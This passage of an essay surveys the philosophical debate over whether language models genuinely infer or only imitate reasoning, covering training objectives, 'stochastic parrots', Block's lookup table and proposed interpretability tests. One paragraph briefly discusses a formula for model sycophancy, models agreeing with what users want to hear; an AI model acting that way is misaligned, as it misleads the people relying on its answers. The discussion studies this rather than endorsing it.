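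McCoy and colleagues note that they chose tasks a short program could perform perfectly, and that language models are most impressive on tasks where no such program exists. Their method also requires researchers to guess the relevant parts and positions in advance, which is easy for a simple sentence but much harder for a legal argument.

Long answers are also harder to explain. Most of these experiments explain how a network produces one token or a short line, but a reasoning model's answer may depend on thousands of earlier tokens. An explanation of a single pass could show how the model completes one line of algebra, but probably not why it dropped an approach two pages earlier.

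Outside researchers can't run these tests on the leading closed models, so any claim about what happens inside them is partly extrapolation. It seems safe to expect that these models compute intermediate results, since researchers have found them in networks ranging from one-layer models to models with 70 billion parameters. It seems about as safe to expect that they also use narrow rules and direct recall, which researchers have found in many of the same kinds of model. Researchers don't know how much each contributes when a frontier model proves a theorem.

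## Can the training objective show that a model does not infer?

Some critics think we can tell from how a network was trained whether it infers, without looking inside it.

1. Developers trained the model only to predict tokens and to please raters.
2. Neither objective rewards valid inference as such.
3. Therefore, whatever looks like inference in the model's answers is imitation.

The claim about training was true of InstructGPT but is false of the strongest reasoning models, whose developers also reward answers that pass an automatic check. This doesn't by itself defeat the argument, because a check on final answers doesn't reward valid inference as such either. DeepSeek-R1-Zero received the same reward for a right answer whether or not the steps before it were sound. A check in Lean does reward valid inference, because a proof passes only if every step follows.

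The claim that neither objective rewards inference as such is true only because of the words "as such". Inference can lower the log loss, for example when the text lists products followed by their factors. But the loss depends only on the probabilities the network produces, not on how it computes them. For the same reason, neither objective rewards imitation as such. Someone could therefore swap "inference" and "imitation" throughout the argument, keep both premises as true as before, and conclude that whatever looks like imitation is really inference.

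The argument depends on a further premise, that training gives a network only the abilities its objective directly rewards. The small network that learned to add by combining angles is a counterexample, because it was trained to minimise log loss, which does not directly reward trigonometry. This refutes the premise as a general rule but does not show what any particular chat model does.

A weaker version of the argument is worth keeping. A model that has read a great deal of human reasoning might produce good reasoning by copying it, so a right answer is weaker evidence of inference than it would be from a system that had read nothing. Suppose a system that infers would solve 95% of problems, familiar or not, while an imitator would solve 90% of the familiar ones and 5% of the unfamiliar ones. If we start with even odds, one right answer to a familiar problem raises the probability of inference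 from 50% to 51%, while one right answer to an unfamiliar problem raises it to 95%. We therefore still need to test the model, and its training history affects which tests are informative.

### From parrots to a stochastic core

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that training text contains only the forms of a language, not the meanings paired with them. People who talk to each other also keep track of what the other person believes and intends. A language model's text can't be based on an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader, they write, "because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener". In their view, readers supply the coherence themselves, because they interpret any fluent text as someone's attempt to tell them something. They call the model a "stochastic parrot" that stitches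 words together according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning.

Bender and colleagues wrote about models such as BERT and GPT-3, and were concerned more with understanding than with inference. They also cited experiments in which removing accidental cues from comprehension tests exposed a lack of understanding, so their case doesn't rest on training alone. But the part of it that does rest on training alone is too strong. Othello-GPT's training text never mentioned a board, yet the network computed one and used it to predict moves. Language models may also model their readers. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that training against a reward model makes it especially plausible that a language model learns to represent people's states of mind. None of this shows that a model intends to communicate, which is much harder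 to test.

Even a system with no access to meaning might be able to infer. From "all squirgles are splonky" and "Gilfred is a squirgle", anyone can conclude that Gilfred is splonky without knowing what the words mean. This example comes from *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022), which sceptics often cite. Shanahan usually denies that these systems have beliefs, but he finds it harder to say whether they reason, because formal logic doesn't depend on content.

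On his account, someone who gives a model the words "All humans are mortal and Socrates is human therefore" is asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text, and not instructing it to deduce anything. A model that seems to reason correctly does so by "mimicking well-formed arguments" in its training text or its prompt. Training on human preference rankings only skews the statistics slightly. Before this training, a model might complete "Boris Frump is a", where Frump is an imaginary politician, with praise or an insult. Afterwards, it might complete it with "well-known politician".

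Reinforcement learning on checked answers changed R1-Zero's accuracy and the length of its answers so much that "slightly" is no longer the right word, and the statistics of human text are a poor guide to what the model will write.

Shanahan also states what would change his verdict. People can trust a theorem prover because the causal structure of its computation mirrors the structure of the inference. To trust a language model's arguments fully, researchers would have to reverse engineer it and find a similar mechanism. This condition concerns the model's mechanism rather than its training, and one of his thought experiments gives training even less weight. He imagines a model that starts by producing random tokens and learns from rankings alone. An astronomical number of raters favour the occasional word, then phrases, then whole sentences. Eventually the model might match one trained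 on prediction. Shanahan concludes that the nature of the final product matters more than the process that made it.

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent defence. It discusses abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it, such as seeing a wet lawn and supposing that it rained. In inference to the best explanation, the reasoner also compares several hypotheses and accepts the one that explains the evidence best.

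If a user asks why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may mention a weak battery and thick engine oil, then settle on the battery. Floridi and colleagues deny that the model weighed the two explanations. They hold that it has a stochastic core, which samples likely words, and that its answers only look like abduction, because the people who wrote its training text often explain things this way. In their view, the model generates hypotheses without testing them and tends to offer an explanation even when a careful person would ask for more information.

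The randomness matters little. Developers can remove it by always choosing the most probable token, and a procedure that uses random numbers can still be sound, as a standard test for large primes is. The important claim is that the network works by association, without explicit rules or a model of the world.

### Replies about performance and world knowledge

Models sometimes outperform people on reasoning tests. Floridi and colleagues explain that a model's training data may have included many similar problems, from which it learned patterns that people find unintuitive. For instance, GPT-4's good results on a test of abstract visual puzzles might reflect descriptions of such puzzles in its training text. They compare the model to a student who has studied many worked solutions and can handle another problem in the same format. If a puzzle is changed in an unfamiliar way, people can adapt,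 but the model may fail. They also cite a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often accepted fallacious arguments unless the prompt told them to be critical.

This reply makes a claim about behaviour, so evidence can count against it. Floridi and colleagues' evidence comes mostly from GPT-3 and GPT-4, and newer models have given mixed results on problems with a twist, such as the altered riddles. But worked solutions can't explain how AI systems solved open problems in 2026, and the phrase "sporadic outperformance", which Floridi and colleagues use, poorly describes that wave of results.

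Floridi and colleagues also consider the opposite objection, that models' answers should not resemble human abduction at all because abduction depends on common sense and knowledge of causes, which models supposedly lack. They reply that models have absorbed a vast amount of causal knowledge as associations between words. A person who sees smoke infers a real fire, whereas a model given the word "smoke" outputs "fire" because its training text mentions them together as effect and cause. It will also name fire if asked for a possible cause of smoke. The model lacks experience, since it has never pushed a cup off a table, but Floridi and colleagues allow that its knowledge enables "some degree of commonsense reasoning".

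If a network has stored the fact that batteries weaken in the cold, and uses it to get from a cold morning to a weak battery, it has used a fact about the world to reach a conclusion. It matters little that the fact came from text, since most people learned from text or teachers that continents move, and they can still reason from it.

Researchers would need an experiment to tell whether a model uses such a fact or only continues a familiar phrase. They could add to the prompt that the car's headlights are bright, which counts against a weak battery, and see whether the model changes its explanation. Car forums discuss headlights too, so a better test would describe an invented machine and ask why it had stopped.

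Floridi and colleagues also point out that GPT-5.1, a reasoning model, is still a token-completion model that writes hidden tokens as a scratchpad before its answer. But a theorem prover could also print its proof one token at a time, and a mathematician types one character at a time, so the format of the output doesn't determine what computes each token. Their reply also omits the training on checkable answers, so it doesn't address whether a different objective might have produced a different mechanism.

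### Training and mechanism

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call the general mistake the "Redescription Fallacy". It consists of denying that a system could have an ability because a simpler description of the system leaves the ability out. A piano can produce harmony even though it is a set of hammers that strike strings, and brain activity can amount to thinking even though it is neurons firing. The simpler description rules out the ability only if there is evidence that no system of that kind could have it.

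Evidence like this exists for some tasks, such as long serial problems that a transformer probably can't solve without written steps. But that limit comes from the architecture and would apply under any training objective.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues argue that "it predicts the next token" can replace "it infers" only if the two explanations compete and the one about tokens is better. Often they don't compete. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a prediction task and a logic problem, so a network could predict the next word by solving the logic problem.

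Saying that a model predicts tokens is also uninformative, because it fits anything the model might write. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so prediction alone can't explain why the first can answer questions about pitchers but can't help with whisking an egg.

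The objective does explain some of GPT-4's behaviour. McCoy, Yao and colleagues used it to predict the model's bias towards probable text. But a biased model can still have a procedure for a task, as GPT-4 evidently did for the cipher.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber also argue that later training changes what a model is for. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy because its makers adapted it for children, adding colours and moulds. People use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers designed it to displace water and have changed it little since, so that is still its function. A chat model resembles Play-Doh because its developers adapt it to answer questions. This is a good reply to the claim that a chat model's function is only to predict tokens. It doesn't show whether the model infers, because things with the same function can work in different ways, as mechanical and electronic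 clocks do.

### The comparison with evolution

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues from training that any implicit beliefs a model has are about statistical correlations between tokens, because models learn to predict tokens from start to finish. The same reasoning would absurdly imply that all human beliefs are about descendants, because natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave them. Yet people can work out the date of the next eclipse, although selection never favoured astronomy as such.

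Grzankowski, Downes and Forber add a mathematical connection. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, a successful response gains weight, much as a successful type of organism becomes more common in a population. The ideal solution to preference training has exactly this form:

$$\underbrace{\pi^*(y)}_{\text{new share}} \;=\; \underbrace{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}_{\text{old share}} \times \frac{\overbrace{e^{r(y)/\beta}}^{\text{fitness}}}{\underbrace{Z}_{\text{average fitness}}}$$

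Shapira and colleagues' formula for sycophancy also has a counterpart in biology, an equation the geneticist George Price published in 1970 for how selection changes the average of a trait. Apart from a term for differences between parents and offspring, Price's equation is the same covariance divided by the same kind of average. It holds however an organism produces the trait. Similarly, the sycophancy formula gives the change in how often a model agrees, but it can't show whether the model agrees from habit or after working out what the user wants to hear.

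The comparison has weak points that Grzankowski, Downes and Forber don't discuss. The mathematical connection fits reinforcement learning better than next-token training, where the loss uses the correct token directly instead of the outcome of a response the model tried. Evolution also shows only that selection for one thing can produce another, not that it always does, since bacteria reproduce successfully but can't prove theorems.

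The most serious difference is that our distant ancestors had no collection of correct reasoning to copy. A language model's training text is full of conclusions that people reached by inference, and copying the form of their arguments lowers the loss. Imitation could therefore realistically explain a model's success, but not the origin of human reasoning. So the comparison refutes the claim that training on prediction rules out inference, but it gives little reason to think that a given model infers.

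### What would count as inference?

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that shows why good answers may not be enough to show intelligence. As Millière and Buckner recount it, a "very large and clever team" works for a very long time to fill a table with sensible replies to anything a judge might ask. The machine looks up each reply and converses as well as an adult. Most philosophers agree that it isn't intelligent, because the team did all the thinking when it wrote the table.

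The machine would pass any test that changes the content of the questions, because its table already includes the changed questions. It would fail only a test of intermediate results, because it produces none between the question and the reply. Behaviour alone therefore can't prove that a system infers, no matter how varied the tests are.

In practice, though, behaviour can rule out a complete lookup table. If a conversation has just two sensible continuations at each token, then 1,000 tokens allow $2^{1000}$ conversations, or about $10^{301}$. The observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms, and a large model has around $10^{12}$ parameters. A real model could store only a tiny part of such a table and would need another method for the rest. Millière and Buckner suggest treating "it only looks things up" as the default hypothesis, and they argue that the evidence refutes it because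 models can also blend patterns from their training text into new outputs. But blending patterns isn't necessarily inference, so refuting the table leaves open whether the model infers.

The philosopher Paul Boghossian sets a stricter requirement in *What Is Inference?* (2014). He holds that a person infers only if they take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. This condition separates inference from mere association. A depressed person may think "I'm having fun" and then, by habit, "but there is so much suffering in the world". The first thought causes the second, but the person doesn't infer the second from the first.

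It is hard to specify what "taking" involves. Suppose someone concludes that 91 isn't prime from the premises that 91 is 7 × 13 and that no prime is the product of two smaller numbers. If they also have to believe "these premises support the conclusion", that belief looks like a third premise. They would then need a further belief that all three support the conclusion, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll described this regress in 1895. Boghossian tentatively answers that the reasoner follows a rule of inference, and that rule-following may have no deeper analysis. Critics add that the condition is too demanding, because young children and animals seem to infer things without any view about what supports what.

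If taking premises to support a conclusion requires a conscious judgement, then experiments on circuits won't show that a language model makes one. Nor will a sentence such as "this follows because" in the chain of thought, since a model can write reasons it didn't use. On a less demanding reading, the network has to represent one statement as supporting another and draw the conclusion because of that. Researchers could test this by looking for activity that distinguishes valid arguments from invalid ones, editing it so that a valid argument registers as invalid, and checking whether the model stops drawing the conclusion.

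Functional accounts require only the right causal organisation. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues use the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of belief as an example. On his account, to believe something is to have an internal state that has that content and plays the causal role beliefs play in everyday explanations. A system could have such a state without being conscious. Shanahan's standard for a trustworthy reasoner and the definition of inference in terms of intermediate results are also functional. The experiments in which researchers replace one intermediate value and predict the new answer provide the evidence these accounts require.

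It is hard to decide how closely the organisation has to match. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues give the example that people usually feel discomfort when evidence contradicts their beliefs. A very detailed theory would count this discomfort as part of belief, while a very loose one would imply that a chess computer has beliefs. They defend attributing undemanding states such as beliefs to language models, but they list "rational deliberation" among the states that may require much more. Their defence therefore doesn't cover inference if inference amounts to deliberation.

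Cappelen and Dever (2025) go much further. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their "Whole Hog Thesis", that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans". They start from how observers make sense of a chatbot, by attributing a whole set of beliefs, desires and abilities at once. They don't test its internal organisation, so their method differs from that of the functional accounts they are sometimes grouped with. A coherent conversation supports that kind of attribution, but Block's machine could also hold one, so conversation alone can't show whether a model infers or only looks up its replies in a perfect table.

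These accounts disagree even about systems whose workings are known in detail.

| System | Does it have the right causal organisation? | Does it take premises to support a conclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Block's table of replies | No | No |
| The 500 narrow rules for adding numbers up to 99 | Arguably, within that range | Probably not |
| The network that adds around a circle | Yes, for its 113 numbers | Probably not |
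| Claude 3.5 Haiku getting from Dallas to Austin | Partly, since it also uses a direct association | Unknown |

### How should researchers measure it?

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks the available methods aren't good enough to settle such questions. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms. She recommends borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, which, like AI, can't reliably explain themselves. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) makes a similar proposal. It assumes that cognition can arise in systems with very different structures, and notes that researchers now look for it in bees, octopuses and slime moulds.

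Mitchell's cautionary example is Clever Hans, the horse that Bachmann and Nagarajan's cheat is named after. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst exposed the trick by having people ask the horse questions whose answers they didn't know, and the horse failed. Tests with altered riddles and new numbers work in much the same way, since they remove a cue that would let a model succeed without the ability in question.

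Methods for studying babies might also work on language models. Psychologists measure how long a baby looks at an impossible event, such as a solid object passing through a wall, because babies tend to look longer at what surprises them. The comparable measure for a language model is log loss, which is easier to obtain. Researchers could give the model premises about squirgles and compare its loss on a valid conclusion with its loss on an equally fluent invalid one. The model wouldn't have to explain or defend anything, so its ability to produce convincing text wouldn't affect the result.

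Even if Mitchell is right that models don't reason *like humans*, they could still infer in some other way. The network that adds around a circle uses a method that isn't taught in schools, and its answers are always right. On functional accounts, a strange mechanism counts as inference as long as it gets from premises to conclusion in the right way.

### Disputes of fact and disputes over a word

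If two people would still disagree after learning everything about how a system works and what it can do, their dispute is about the meaning of a word rather than about facts. The 500 narrow rules for addition are a clear example. Everyone can see exactly how the rules work and where they fail, so people who disagree about whether this is inference would still expect the same answer to every sum.

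In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says his earlier paper was about words in this sense. He rejects reading it as a claim that a chat model can't have beliefs because it is "just" a next-token predictor. His point was that "belief" ordinarily applies to creatures that can find things out and change what they do. A person who is asked whether a pot is full of water can go and look, but a simple chatbot can't, so the word needs caveats when applied to the chatbot. The caveats become less necessary as developers add cameras, tools and robot bodies, although the language model inside may still predict tokens.

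But people who say that models can't reason usually base predictions on that claim. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, observes that they conclude that AI won't discover anything new, or that it will always fail when a line of reasoning leads to an unfamiliar case. The mathematical results of 2026 have already refuted the prediction about discovery. A sceptic can accept those results and still refuse to call what models do "reasoning", but then has to give up the predictions that made the word seem important.

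Floridi and colleagues make both kinds of claim. Their claims that language models fail when a problem has a new twist and that they lack an internal model of the world are factual. But they also write that a language model does perform an inference "in that sense", meaning a purely statistical choice of the next word. Whether statistical inference deserves the term they reserve for people depends partly on how one defines that term.

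Some of the remaining disagreement is about the burden of proof. Millière and Buckner start from the hypothesis that a model only looks things up, and ask for evidence against it. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues start from the way people naturally describe a coherent conversational partner, and ask for a reason to withdraw that description. The starting point matters less as evidence accumulates. It hardly matters for small networks whose mechanisms researchers have analysed in detail, but it matters much more for the leading closed models, because outside researchers can't inspect how those models work.
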